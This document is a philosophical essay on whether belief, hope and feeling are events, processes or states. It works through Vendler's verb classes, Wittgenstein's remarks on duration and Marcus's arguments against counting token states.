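# Are belief, hope and feeling discrete events, as physical processes are?

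## What is being asked when we ask whether a belief is an event?

Philosophers of mind and brain scientists often speak of a belief, a hope or a feeling as something that occurs in a person's head at a particular moment, much as a discharge occurs in a nerve cell. If that is what it is, it makes sense to look for it, to date it, and to ask whether it is the same thing as a physical process in the same place. Whether beliefs, hopes and feelings are things of that kind is a question in metaphysics, the part of philosophy that studies what kinds of things exist and how they relate.

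A woman has believed for ten years that her brother is honest. On Monday she hopes that he will call. He does not, and late in the evening she feels a pang. One can ask when the belief, the hope and the pang each began, how long each took, how many of each there were and where each was.

The pang is the easiest case. It began a little after ten, when she looked at the phone, and ended within a minute. She had one pang, or two if it came back while she was brushing her teeth. If asked where it happened, she might point to her chest and a neurologist to her brain, but both would think the question made sense.

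Her belief that he is honest is less easy to date. It may have begun when he owned up to something that nobody would have found out, or it may have formed so slowly that no date is right. It lasted ten years, but she was never halfway through believing it, as she might have been halfway through building a cathedral. Counting is harder still. She also believes that he would hand in a lost purse and that he does not cheat at cards, and it is not obvious whether these are further beliefs or the same belief described in different ways. It is also unclear where the belief was last March, while she slept on a train. "In her head" is the natural answer, but it may mean only that the belief was hers.

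The hope could be like either of them. If hoping means thinking of his call with a certain longing, then she hoped perhaps eight times on Monday, for a few seconds each. If it is a condition she was in from breakfast to bedtime, even during meetings, then she hoped all day, and it is odd to ask how many times.

### Particulars, types and tokens

A particular is an individual item that exists or occurs once, such as this chair or yesterday's storm. A universal is a feature or kind that many things can share, such as being red. In *Why There Are No Token States*, Marcus gives the example of crossing Columbus Avenue twice in one day. The two crossings are two events, each with its own date. Crossing Columbus Avenue, as a kind of act, has no date, because only its instances begin and end. Marcus adds that a crossing is a different particular from the man who crosses, since the crossing lasts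 about fifteen seconds and the man lasts much longer. So if the sister's pang is a particular, it exists in addition to the sister, and on Monday night there was one more thing to count than if she had felt nothing.

Philosophers often put much the same contrast in terms of types and tokens. A type is a kind, and a token is one instance of it. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the pair in 1906 with an example from printing, where a page may contain about twenty *the*s although English has only one word "the". Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, gives the example of a note to his daughter in which "remember" appears once and "homework" three times. The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens.

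Monday's pang and another like it on Thursday would be two tokens of one type. Now suppose that the mother also believes that the brother is honest. People naturally say both that mother and daughter share a belief and that each has her own. There are certainly two believers, but it is much less clear whether there are also two individual believings, each distinct from the woman who has it. Such supposed individual instances of a state are called "token states". Many philosophers of mind take them for granted, but Marcus holds that there are none, and Steward (2000), in *The Ontology of Mind*, also wants to drop the category. Everyday talk is little help here, and according to *Content Essentialism*, the ordinary ways of telling one belief from another settle nothing about belief-state tokens.

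### Events, processes and states

An event, in the sense used here, is something that happens, that we can date and count, and that is complete only when it is over. A lightning strike is an event. Crossing a street is another, so a man who turns back halfway has not crossed it. A process goes on for a time without a built-in end point. If an iron gate rusts all spring and someone stops the rust by painting it in June, the gate has still rusted. A state is a condition that something is in throughout a period. A block of ice that is solid from midnight to noon is solid at every moment in between.

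Physicists and chemists record events such as strikes and collisions, but they also record that a sample is solid or that it is at twenty degrees. The solidity of ice is as physical as a collision, even though it does not happen at a moment. Denying that a belief is an event therefore does not by itself imply that the belief is not physical. Marcus argues that one can reject token states, as he does, and still hold that there is no world outside the physical one and that every physical effect has a complete history of physical causes.

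Some of the disagreement is only about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) sets out a classic list of four sorts of event: activities (Anita walks uphill), accomplishments (she climbs the mountain), achievements (she reaches the top) and states (she knows the shortest way). If "event" covers all four, a belief is an event by definition. Other authors use "event" only for instantaneous happenings, such as reaching the top, and call whatever takes time a process. *An Ontology for Event Semantics* (1995), a Stanford dissertation, treats events, processes and states as sorts that never overlap. It groups processes with events as things that occur, and with states as things that come in stretches or chunks. Whether a belief is an event is a substantive question only if "event" is defined narrowly enough to exclude states.

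A mental phenomenon may involve both a state and an occurrence. Steward (2016), reviewing Matthew Soteriou's *The Mind's Construction*, explains his account of pain. A person in pain is in a state, but is in it because something is going on, say in the shoulder. A proper description of the state has to mention what is going on there, and describing what is going on there as a pain requires mentioning how it makes the person feel. On an account like this, the sister's being hurt on Monday night is a state and the pang is an occurrence, and neither makes full sense without the other.

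### Attitudes and dispositions

Belief and hope, unlike an itch, are propositional attitudes, that is, attitudes to something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their standard form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". An attitude's content is what it is about or represents. Different attitudes can have the same content. The sister hopes that her brother will call tonight, and a neighbour who owes him money may fear that he will. The pang is harder to classify, because it could be a feeling about the missed call or just a sensation that the missed call caused.

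Mental states can also be occurrent, meaning active in the mind now, or dispositional, meaning held even when inactive. The same distinction applies to physical things. "Salt dissolves in water" is true of salt in a dry cupboard because it describes what the salt would do if someone dropped it in water, whereas "some salt is dissolving" describes something happening now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the mental example of a man who thinks plaid ties are hideous but hardly ever has the thought. The sister's belief was likewise inactive for nearly all of its ten years. It became active one afternoon when a colleague asked whether her brother could be trusted with the office keys, and she thought "of course".

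Imagine that a woman has held a belief for ten years, and at three o'clock one afternoon she has a thought that expresses it. One might say that the belief itself came to the front of her mind, or that the thought was only a manifestation of the belief, as dissolving is a manifestation of being soluble, and the belief itself never occurred. The encyclopedia points out that a strict dispositionalist, for whom believing just is being prone to act and react in certain ways, may have to accept the second description, because a passing thought is not the right sort of thing to be a belief. So "the belief occurred to her at three o'clock" is ambiguous. It may mean that a thought went through her head at three, which looks like an event, or that the belief she had held for ten years took place at three, which is a much stranger claim.

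Dispositions can be physical, just as states can. *The Identity Theory*, a text on how dispositions relate to the structure of things, gives fragility, flammability, mass and charge as examples of dispositions.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a belief is a discrete event, as physical processes are, may be asking what category a belief belongs to, whether it is identical with something physical, or whether it is a separate item inside the person. People often confuse these questions.

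The question of category is whether a belief is an event, a process or a state, and whether there are individual tokens of it to count. This assumes that these categories fit the mind, which McGinn doubts in *Mental Ontology*. He thinks philosophers took the type-token model from letters of the alphabet and coloured objects, and that nobody has shown that minds have the same structure.

The question of identity is whether a belief, hope or pang is the same thing as something physical, rather than a separate thing that always accompanies it. The distinction between types and tokens matters here because, as Liebesman notes, the sentence "mental states are physical states" has two readings. According to type identity, each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state, so wherever there is pain there is the same kind of thing in the nervous system. According to token identity, which is the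 weaker claim, each individual pain is some individual physical event or state, though yours and an octopus's may be of different physical kinds. McGinn gives a model for token identity in which every coloured object is also a shaped object, yet no colour is a shape. He goes on to argue that this model fails for events. For individual events, Mellor (1998), in *Events and facts*, mentions a possible test, which is to compare their causes and effects. If a headache shares all of these with something that happens in the brain, the two are one event.

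The question of separateness is about how the system is put together. On one view, the sister's belief is a record in her memory that she retrieves when the office keys come up. On a rival view, it is a pattern in what she does, says and feels, with no single underlying state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this pattern to a character trait, since someone can be an extravert without any one mental state making her so. Even if beliefs are stored records, there may not be one record per belief. The same encyclopedia describes theories on which a person holds several redundant copies of a belief in different compartments of memory. There can also be far more beliefs than records. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it is implausible that each of these beliefs has its own record.

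An answer to one of these questions can restrict the answers to the others without settling them. A storm at sea is a physical event, and a calm sea is in a physical state, but neither the storm nor the calm is a component that one could lift out of the water. A shopping list on a fridge door is a separate item, but it is an object, not an event. If the sister's belief is a state and the firing of some group of her nerve cells is an event in the narrow sense, then the belief is not that firing, since nothing is both a state and an event in that sense. The belief could still be physical. It might be a physical state of her brain, or she might be in that state because of how her brain is wired. Even those who think that believing involves a stored record need to distinguish two things, because "the belief" may mean the record or the state of having it stored.

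This matters first for the claim that the mind is the brain. Anyone who makes that claim has to say what they are equating with what. Marcus complains that philosophers have put great effort into the words "mental" and "physical" and very little into "state", "event" and "process", on which the claim equally depends.

The question also bears on how we explain what people do. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside. The "because" sounds causal. Experimenters treat belief as a cause as well. In smoking studies that the encyclopedia describes, some people get cigarettes with nicotine and others get cigarettes without it, and the experimenters tell half of each group that there is nicotine and the other half that there isn't. The encyclopedia reports that believing one is getting nicotine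 does more to relieve cravings than getting it. But the dissertation *Occurrent Belief* presses an old argument that only events can be causes. If that is right, and a belief is only ever a state, it is puzzling how the sister's trust in her brother could make her hand over the keys.

Whether a belief is an event also affects whether a brain scan could find it. A scan taken at three o'clock shows what the brain is doing at that moment. If the sister's belief is an event, it is either there to find then or it is not. If it is a disposition, her idle brain's activity may carry no trace of it, and a researcher would do better to look at the wiring, or at how she responds over many occasions. Machines raise a similar difficulty. Much of the older literature credited thermostats and chess computers with beliefs only on strongly dispositional theories, or in a borrowed sense. The Open Encyclopedia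 of Cognitive Science suggests that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, might count as believers on more theories than that, if their inner representations are complex enough. Even so, a program could have a belief without having any single part that an engineer could identify as the belief.

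## Which mental phenomena happen, and which hold for a time?

Philosophers have mostly approached this question by looking at verbs. We ask when the brother called, but how long his sister has believed him honest, and swapping the questions would sound odd. If such patterns of usage are systematic, they may show which remarks about minds report events and which report conditions. The best-known attempt to systematize them is Zeno Vendler's paper "Verbs and Times" (1957). *Verbs, Times and Objects*, written sixty years later, points out that Vendler inherited much of his scheme from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had drawn similar distinctions piecemeal in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

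### Vendler's classes and two revisions

Vendler's four classes are states (knowing the way), activities (walking uphill), accomplishments (climbing the mountain) and achievements (reaching the top). He starts with the question "What are you doing?" Someone can answer "I am walking", but nobody answers "I am knowing the way" or "I am believing that it is Monday". In his view, this is because walking consists of phases that follow one another and knowing does not.

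Verbs that pass this test describe either activities or accomplishments. Activities, such as walking and rusting, have still taken place if they stop early, whereas accomplishments, such as walking to the shops and crossing a street, have not. The two kinds also differ in their parts. If a woman ran for an hour, she ran during every part of that hour, but if she wrote a letter in an hour, she did not write the letter in any shorter part of it.

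Verbs that fail the opening test apply either to a period or to an instant. We can ask "How long have you known him?" but not "How long did you notice that for?", so knowing is a state and noticing is an achievement. Achievement verbs sometimes appear in the continuous tense, as when climbers "were reaching the summit" over three hours. *Verbs, Times and Objects* explains that such a sentence describes the climbers' final push, which is an accomplishment, and that they reach the summit only at the end.

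Anthony Kenny, in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), reduces the classes to three by grouping accomplishments and achievements as "performances". He compares the continuous tense with the perfect. A woman who is pondering has already pondered, but one who is solving a crossword has not yet solved it. Alexander Mourelatos, in "Events, Processes, and States" (1978), separates states from occurrences and divides occurrences into events, which we count, and processes, which come in amounts. If a volcano erupted three times, there were three eruptions. If a man hummed all morning, there was a lot of humming, but no particular number of hummings.

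Activities are hard to classify because they resemble states in having no built-in end point and events in unfolding over time. Smith (1999) argues in *Activities* that they belong with events. This matters for the mind because several feelings are activities, if they fit any class at all.

### Twelve mental verbs

The sister noticed at about ten that her phone had been silent all day. Her noticing happened at a particular time but had no duration, so it is an achievement. Deciding is also an achievement. Someone can say "I'm deciding whether to ring him" for a quarter of an hour, but the activity that lasts that long is deliberation, and the decision comes at the end of it. Judging is momentary if it means concluding that he has forgotten, but "I judge him to be honest" may report an opinion that the speaker has held for years.

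Solving and pondering are easier to classify. Solving a crossword is an accomplishment, because someone who gives up halfway has not solved it. Pondering is an activity, since a person can be interrupted after five minutes and still have pondered for that time.

Believing and knowing both count as states on every test, although "Now I know!" sounds like the report of an event. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who watches someone write down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly exclaims that he can go on. Perhaps the formula n² + n − 1 occurred to him, perhaps he noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10, or perhaps he simply felt that it was easy. None of these occurrences is his understanding of the series, because the formula, for example, could have occurred to him without his understanding the series. He gained an ability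 at that moment, and we can date its beginning without treating the ability itself as an event.

A further test shows that "ache", "feel sad" and "hope" behave like both state verbs and activity verbs. In English, an activity verb normally has to be in the continuous to report what is going on now, as in "I am walking", because "I walk" reports a habit. State verbs can describe the present without it, as in "I believe you". "Ache", "feel sad" and "hope" can describe the present in either form, as in "my tooth aches" and "my tooth is aching", "I feel sad" and "I am feeling sad", or "I hope he calls" and "I am hoping he calls".

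For Mourelatos, a pang is an event because pangs can be counted. It isn't one of Vendler's accomplishments, because it has no endpoint it must reach to count as a pang, and it isn't one of his achievements, because it lasts a few seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* says that linguists since Vendler distinguish "at least" four classes, and that some add a class for brief single happenings such as a cough. A pang fits that class better than any of Vendler's.

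| Verb | Continuous tense? | Question that fits | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| notice | no | When? | achievement (event) |
| decide | yes, for the deliberation | When? | achievement (event); **doubtful** if deliberating counts as part of deciding |
| judge | rarely | When? | achievement (event); **doubtful**, since it can also report a standing opinion |
| solve | yes | How long did it take? | accomplishment (event) |
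| ponder | yes | For how long? | activity (process) |
| ache | yes, but not needed | For how long? | activity (process); **doubtful**, since it also behaves like a state verb |
| believe | no | Since when? | state |
| know | no | Since when? | state, though "Now I know!" marks its beginning |
| hope | yes, but not needed | For how long? | state; **doubtful**, since it can also describe an episode |
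| love | rarely | For how long? | state |
| feel sad | yes, but not needed | For how long? | **doubtful** between state and process |
| feel a pang | just about | When? How many? | event; **doubtful** which of Vendler's classes it fits |

Some of the rows are doubtful because one verb can have uses in several classes, as Vendler found with "see". Spotting a bird takes no time, and Ryle had argued that this is true of seeing in general, as it is of winning. But a witness who says that he saw the killer all the time he was in the courtroom is describing something that lasted, and someone who saw *Carmen* last night may say that it took three hours. *Verbs, Times and Objects* concludes that we should not ask which single temporal category perception belongs to. "Feeling" covers at least as many different things as "seeing" does, so one answer is unlikely to fit all feelings.

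The tests also depend partly on English. German has no regular continuous tense, so the opening test cannot be put to a German speaker in the same form. German speakers still know that someone can believe a thing while asleep but cannot ponder it then. *Verbs, Times and Objects* therefore treats Vendler's enquiry as one about our concepts, with English verbs as evidence. On this reading, a test that works only in English is weak evidence, and the tests about interruption and duration are stronger. Belief also gives the clearest result on those tests. Some philosophers infer from such tests that there are no individual states of belief to count, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

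### Wittgenstein on expecting, believing and hoping

Wittgenstein had been asking about the timing of mental phenomena for years before Vendler's paper appeared. In the *Investigations* he says that expectation is "grammatically" a state, like having an opinion, hoping, knowing and being able to do something. By grammar he means more than syntax. Crane, in *Wittgenstein and Intentionality*, explains this with the remark that one plays patience by oneself. Someone who denies this breaks no rule of syntax but doesn't understand what patience is.

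If having an opinion is a state, we can ask what is in that state. Wittgenstein considers the soul and the mind, then gives the deliberately plain answer that it is the person, Mr N.N. He thinks we learn more by asking what leads us to say that someone holds an opinion, reached it at a certain time or has changed it. For the sister, the evidence would include her leaving her keys with her brother and not checking his story about the car. The events in such a history can have dates even if the opinion is not one of them.

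He also separates believing from thinking. When he sat down on his chair, he believed that it would bear him, but the thought of its collapsing never crossed his mind. When someone says that he held fast to a belief in spite of everything another man did, there may have been a good deal of thinking and a constant struggle to keep the belief up. Both cases involve a belief, but only the second requires anything to be going on. This agrees with the table. It also explains why belief can sometimes seem like an activity, since what goes on is the effort to keep believing.

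"Expect" has a similar double use. "I am expecting him" may mean only that I would be surprised if he didn't come, or it may mean that I am eagerly waiting. Wittgenstein suggests that a language could have a different verb for each meaning, and that it might serve psychology better than ours. He says the same of "hope". If he is right, the entry for "hope" is doubtful because we use one word where two would be clearer, and we don't need to posit something that is half state and half process.

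Wittgenstein saw differences among mental states. He lists depression, excitement and pain among the things we call mental states, and notes that someone can be in continuous pain since yesterday. We also say that we have understood a word since yesterday, but "continuously" sounds wrong there. *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena* (Mole, 2018) quotes a related remark from *Zettel*, a collection of his notes published after his death. There he writes that an interruption of belief would be a period of unbelief, and that falling asleep or attending to something else would not count. A toothache that stops while a person sleeps has been interrupted, but the sister's belief in her brother was not interrupted when she slept on the train.

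### Hope for one second

Wittgenstein asks whether someone could feel ardent love or hope for one second, no matter what came before or after it. He imagines sitting in his room hoping that a friend will bring him some money, and supposes that one minute of this could be cut out of its surroundings. In a world without money or visits, the same words might pass through someone's head, but they would no longer be part of our language, and it is hard to see what would make that minute one of hoping for money. He compares this to a coronation. If gold is the cheapest metal and people think its gleam vulgar, the crown still goes on the king's head in the same way, but the act no longer has its pomp.

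On this argument, the minute counts as one of hope partly because of things outside that minute. That is plausible, and it makes hope hard to find by inspecting a person at an instant. But hope could still be an event. Mole gives the example of the winning goal in a football match. Nobody can tell that it is the winning goal until the match is over, because that depends on the goals that come later, but the ball still crossed the line at a particular moment. An episode of longing at four o'clock might likewise count as hope only because of the friendship and the unpaid bill, and still have happened at four o'clock. So Wittgenstein's example is a stronger objection to the idea that hope is self-contained than to the idea that it happens at a particular time.

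### The stopwatch test

In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein proposes a language-game in which one uses a stopwatch to measure how long an impression lasts. He says that one could not determine the duration of knowledge, ability or understanding in this way. Mole gives good reasons to think that these things have durations all the same. For example, Smith knew Jones's telephone number from the time she looked it up until an announcement of the lottery numbers made her forget it, which is a duration, though a slightly vague one.

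Mole points out that vagueness cannot fully explain why the stopwatch fails, because "impression" is vague too. He thinks several things can make the timing awkward. One is dependence on later facts, as with the winning goal. Another is that some phenomena have a course. *Zettel* says that rage flares up, abates and vanishes, and that sensations have no such course. A pain is fully a pain from its first moment, so one can start the watch at once. Love has to stand the test of time. If something faded within a week, we might say it was not true love, but we would never deny for that reason that a pain had been a pain. On Mole's reading, the love may have begun on a definite day, but nobody could have known then that what had begun was love.

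According to *Zettel*, a spot check can show whether a state of consciousness is still there, but not whether a disposition is. Mole works through one of Wittgenstein's cases. Suppose that a calculation takes a minute and a half, and that I can do it only while my pulse is above a certain rate, below which it will fall at noon. At one minute to noon, can I do the calculation? If I had started at two minutes to, I would be calculating now and would finish in time. If I start now, I will fail. So in one sense I still have the ability, and in another I have already lost it. The same puzzle arises for cooling metal that will soon be too hard to forge, so it is not specific to minds.

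Mole finds another account of hope in Wittgenstein, on which hoping is a way of doing other things. A man who whistles because a friend is coming today is still hoping, even if he isn't thinking about the friend while he whistles. His hoping consists in preparing and glancing at the clock in a cheerful, expectant way, with no further process behind these actions. This would explain why hope seems to go on without ever being an occurrence in its own right. But the account has trouble explaining what a hope or expectation is about. If expecting someone consists in pacing up and down expectantly, something has to make it the expectation of N rather than M. Wittgenstein tried adding that the person says N's name while pacing, but Mole points out that a slip of the tongue could produce the wrong name.

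Finally, Mole suggests that the stopwatch sometimes measures the wrong thing. A player's hand may take two seconds to move a bishop, but under the rules of chess the bishop is simply on one square and then on another. Similarly, the processes by which someone comes to understand a rule may take a measurable time, but we don't consider that time when judging whether she has understood it correctly. So the test does mark a difference between a sensation and a piece of knowledge, but that difference may have any of several sources, only some of which bear on whether a thing happens or holds for a time.

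### How much grammar can settle

Wittgenstein also has a more basic objection to the idea of hidden mental events. He calls it a misleading parallel to say that psychology studies mental processes as physics studies physical ones. The physicist sees and hears the phenomena, thinks about them and reports them, whereas the psychologist observes how the subject behaves. Wittgenstein thinks that philosophers make their crucial mistake before they notice they have said anything contestable, and he compares it to the decisive move in a conjuring trick, which everyone thought innocent. Philosophers talk of processes and states but leave their nature undecided, supposing that they may know more one day. That already commits them to a definite idea of what finding out more would be like.

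He objects to a picture of what remembering must be, but insists that he is not denying that people remember or think. In his view, "a mental process of remembering has just taken place in me" means only "I have just remembered." He also asks why, even if someone found an occurrence common to every case of understanding, that occurrence should be the understanding.

There are fair objections to both remarks. Physicists also study things nobody sees, and they infer an electric current from the movement of a needle much as a psychologist infers a belief from what someone does. People talked about heat and heredity for centuries without deciding what they were, and later researchers still found out. Wittgenstein would probably answer that we knew what it was to investigate heat, whereas with belief we have only assumed that there is something similar to investigate. He allows that one might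 think of knowing the alphabet as a state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, but objects that we would then need a way to find out how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. That objection was strong in 1953, but it is weaker against anyone who can examine the apparatus directly.

Crane raises a related doubt about how much grammatical remarks can explain about the relation between an expectation and what would fulfil it. Wittgenstein's view, as Crane reads him, is that the expectation that the postman will bring the mail is simply the one that the postman's bringing the mail fulfils, and that there is nothing more to explain. Crane supposes that the local parson, Mr Smith, secretly works as a postman and turns up on Tuesday with the mailbag. His arrival fulfils the expectation, but someone who understood the word "expect" perfectly well might not know that it would, because they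 lacked a piece of knowledge about the world.

Crane does not discuss duration, but his point carries over to some extent. A person can master the verb "believe" without knowing what goes on in a believer's head. *Verbs, Times and Objects* allows for this by considering only "manifest" temporal properties, those we can recognise by reflecting on our own case. For example, we can recognise in this way that reading a sentence took a few moments, but not that it depended on electrical pulses of a certain frequency.

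The verbs still matter to some extent, because they determine what we are asking about. A state may well depend on a continuous process, as a room's warmth depends on the motion of its molecules. When physicists discovered this, they did not show that warmth happens at a moment, or that a room warm all day was warm only intermittently. If believing turns out to depend on constant brain activity, it may still be a state, and we would need a further argument to show that we had put it in the wrong category.

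### Thoughts that take no time and experiences that go on

Even conscious thought is hard to class as something that happens. In *God and the Soul* (1969), the British philosopher Peter Geach argues that thoughts lack some of the time relations that physical events have. Saying "my brother has forgotten" takes about a second, one word after another. Geach argues that the thought cannot come in parts like that, because nobody has thought that the brother has forgotten until all the thought's elements are present together. A mental image might last as long as a beetle takes to crawl across a table, but he thinks it is nonsense to say that someone was thinking one particular thought for that long. He holds that thinking is a series of such thoughts, which do not pass gradually into one another.

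Geach took the fact that judging takes no time to count against treating thinking as the activity of a bodily organ. This doesn't seem to follow, since reaching a summit also takes no time and is as physical as the rest of the climb. His observation does support classing judging as an achievement, and it makes a judgement harder to see as a stretch of inner speech. Whether anyone can date a judgement or a decision in the laboratory is a separate question.

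Experience, unlike belief and intention, seems to need constant renewal. Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *Consciousness and the World* (2000), holds that experience is essentially in flux, even when what one experiences stays the same. Someone who stares at a blank wall for a minute has an experience that has to be renewed at every instant, but we can imagine all of a person's beliefs and intentions staying the same while nothing mental is happening to that person. Matthew Soteriou builds on O'Shaughnessy's idea of flux in his account of pain, where being in pain is a state that holds only because something is going on. That account explains why "ache" and "feel sad" can take the simple present, like state verbs, yet still seem to describe something that goes on.

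In "Occurrent States" (2018), Gary Bartlett complains that philosophers use the phrase "occurrent state" without explaining it. Some assume that occurrent states are conscious states, and others that they are manifestations of dispositions. Bartlett rejects both accounts and proposes that an occurrent state is one that is active. This helps with the sister's belief at three o'clock, when a colleague asked about the office keys. On Bartlett's view, a belief can be active without being conscious, as hers may be when she hands over her own keys while talking about something else. But a burglar alarm can be on for ten years, which is a state, and go off once, which is an event. Similarly, if a belief becomes active at three, its becoming active is the event, and the belief is still a state.

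### The results for belief, hope and feeling

Belief is the clearest case of a mental state. It has no phases, it survives sleep and distraction, and it counts as a state on every test that does not depend on a quirk of English. Related events include reaching a belief, calling it to mind and giving it up, and people often say "belief" when they mean one of these. Anyone who claims that belief is itself an event would have to explain how a person's trust can last ten years without lapsing each night, or else say that "belief" has a new meaning in science.

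Hope can be a lasting state or an event. If the sister hoped all Monday that her brother would call, even during meetings in which she never thought of him, she was in a state much like belief, though one that also involved wanting him to call. If she sat by the phone at six and longed for it to ring, her longing was an event with a beginning and an end. But that event counts as hope partly because of her history with him, so even a complete record of that minute might not show what she was hoping for, or that she was hoping at all.

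Most of what we call feeling happens or goes on. A pang is an event that we can date and count. An ache is closer to a process, and the state of being in pain lasts only as long as the ache does. Sadness is harder to classify. The sadness a woman feels as she puts down the phone goes on as an ache does. But she may also be sad about her brother for a whole winter, including evenings when she laughs at a film. In that case "sad" describes a condition with its own course, during which the felt sadness comes and goes.

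## Is a particular belief a thing that can be counted?

Even if belief is a state, it is still open whether the mother and the sister, who both believe that the brother is honest, each have their own token state. Steward thinks it has been a serious mistake to treat states as particulars, like events. Marcus argues for the same conclusion by comparing states with things we know how to count.

Marcus doesn't doubt that people believe things, and he accepts that the two women share a general state, believing the brother honest. In his terms, each of them "exemplifies" that state, as a chair exemplifies redness. A particular chair also "instantiates" the kind *chair*, meaning it is one of the chairs. But a red chair is not "a red", and Marcus thinks that nothing is "a believing" in this sense either.

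### Four differences between states and particulars

Marcus distinguishes states, which hold at every moment of their period, from events, which do not. He thinks this is why we ask how many times Jones crossed the road, but how long Jones has believed that Nixon was a genius. A crossing has a beginning and an end of its own, so we can tell one from the next.

People do sometimes ask how many times the Jell-O has been solid, or how many times a man has weighed over two hundred pounds. Marcus answers that they are counting changes, such as the Jell-O setting or the man reaching that weight. If they ask how often someone has wanted to punch a man, they are counting the times he imagined it with pleasure. Someone who wants to punch the man only because he has been paid to do it may never have imagined it that way.

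A defender of token states could reply that we count the states by counting the changes. Marcus objects that changes can be told apart without reference to any other kind of event, whereas states depend on events for their boundaries. This objection is not decisive, because we count puddles by their edges without concluding that there are no puddles. Someone could similarly define a token belief as one unbroken period of believing, from the day a person forms the belief to the day she gives it up.

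Marcus's next argument is harder to answer. In his example, Jones has always believed that Nixon was a genius, and someone wonders whether his present belief is the one he had last year or an exact duplicate that has replaced it. The same question makes sense about kidneys, because a man who has had kidneys all his life may have had a transplant, and anyone who knows what a kidney is understands the difference. Knowing what a belief is doesn't give us a similar understanding of the difference between a belief that persists and one that a duplicate has replaced. Marcus therefore doubts that we have described two possibilities at all. His objection isn't that Jones would feel the same either way.

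The definition in terms of unbroken stretches implies that Jones has had one belief throughout. But this count is only stipulated, since we could adopt another rule without anything about Jones being different. Suppose the sister lost her trust in her brother for a month after a quarrel and then regained it. We could say she had one belief with a gap in it or two beliefs in succession, and it is hard to see what further fact about her would show that either description was wrong.

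The third argument concerns absences. We can ask how many cupcakes a box contains, but not how many absences of cupcakes it contains. If Marcus crossed Samford Avenue twice in five minutes, it makes no sense to ask how many times he did not cross it. He might have crossed a moment later, or walking on his hands, but those crossings never took place. States differ from events here, because we can ask whether a table was red in 1998 and how long it has been red, and we can ask the same questions about its not being red.

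Some philosophers doubt that there are negative properties such as being not-red. Marcus says he doesn't need them, because his point is only that the same questions make sense in both cases. In sentences such as "He failed to call three times this week", which seem to be counterexamples, we are probably counting the occasions on which he should have called, so Marcus could deal with them much as he deals with the Jell-O.

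The last argument, which Marcus takes from Mourelatos, is that the noun "hate" works like "water". We count crossings and eruptions, but if Jones hated Smith, there was hate, perhaps much hate, and not three hates. We can give "three waters" a meaning, such as three brands or three glasses, but then we are counting brands or glasses. Similarly, "three hatings" could mean three episodes of dwelling on Smith's faults. But Jones might hate Smith for years and hardly ever have such an episode, so counting the episodes is not counting states of hate.

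This seems to me the weakest of the four arguments. "Furniture" and "luggage" are also mass nouns, yet the furniture in a room consists of chairs and tables, which we can count. So the grammar of "hate" cannot show on its own that there are no individual states of hate. But we can use another noun, "chair", to pick out one piece of furniture, and it is not clear what we could use to pick out one state of hate.

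### What states lack

Marcus thinks all four differences exist because states have no principles of identity. A principle of identity determines whether an item at one time is the same item of its kind as an item at another time. For example, the Mississippi is the river Mark Twain knew partly because it has run continuously through roughly the same places from roughly the same sources. A principle of individuation determines how many items of a kind there are. Both differ from a principle of instantiation, which determines only whether something belongs under a heading.

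Someone who knows what "cat" means knows which things are cats, how to count them, and which changes a cat can survive. Knowing what "red" means is only enough to pick out the red things. Whether a red thing is the same one that was here yesterday depends on what sort of thing it is, such as a table or a face. If believing is like being red, we can say who believes that the brother is honest, but there is no further question of whether the sister's believing is the same item from one week to the next.

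We can still count several things. The American flag has three colours, but colours are universals, so counting them is not counting individual instances of redness. In the same way, believing that someone is honest and believing that he is punctual are two different states. We can also count the people at a dinner table who think Nixon was a genius, but Marcus points out that we are then counting diners rather than beliefs. Anthony Kenny, in *The Metaphysics of Mind* (1989), gives the example of asking how many senses of humour Oliver Cromwell had. The question is mistaken, and the answer isn't "one", because having a sense of humour is not a matter of possessing some number of items.

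### The consequence for token identity

The American philosopher Donald Davidson popularized token identity, and philosophers still often express it in terms of states. In *The Essence of the Mental*, Buchanan and Grzankowski formulate it as the claim that every mental state token is identical with some token physical state. One of their examples of a mental state is the belief that Obama is a Democrat.

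If Marcus is right, this claim is neither true nor false of the sister's belief. It treats her trust in her brother and a condition of her brain as items that might be identical. Asking whether they are is like asking whether Cromwell's second sense of humour was drier than his first. Marcus sometimes says that such a theory "cannot be true", but his reason is that the question doesn't arise. Weaker theories, on which physical state tokens realize or constitute mental ones, fail for the same reason.

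We can still ask whether the general state of believing something is the same as some general physical state, or depends on one. A physicalist might welcome Marcus's conclusion, since if there are no token mental states, there are no non-physical ones. The argument does not apply to mental events. Solving a maths problem is an event, and so is the sister's pang, so we can count such events and ask whether each is physical. Marcus argues elsewhere, for different reasons, that token identity fails for events too.

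### Does grammar settle what exists?

Marcus draws much of his account of states from Antony Galton's book *The Logic of Aspect* (1984), but Galton does not think the grammar has such consequences. In his view, "Jane was swimming" and "Jane had a swim" can report the same objective situation, the first as a state of affairs and the second as an event. If he is right, the difference lies in how we describe the situation, and a physicalist could admit that everyday talk of states is unsuited to stating her thesis and look for better terms.

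Marcus replies that nobody has given "objective situation" a clear enough meaning. He asks whether such situations persist or have parts that follow one another, and what makes one situation the same as another. Until we know, we can't tell what it would mean for mental situations to be physical. Galton's *The Ontology of States, Processes, and Events* (2012) later proposed a more detailed scheme, in which processes are abstract patterns of behaviour that may be realized as actual states or events. This partly fills the gap, but it doesn't by itself give a way to count beliefs.

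A more modest objection is that we know from grammar that there are states, but have to discover what they are like, including whether they persist or are replaced. Marcus asks which science could discover this. He thinks an inquiry into whether states persist could only be an inquiry into when objects keep or lose their properties. Being told that Jones's present belief was not the same token as his earlier one would explain nothing about Jones.

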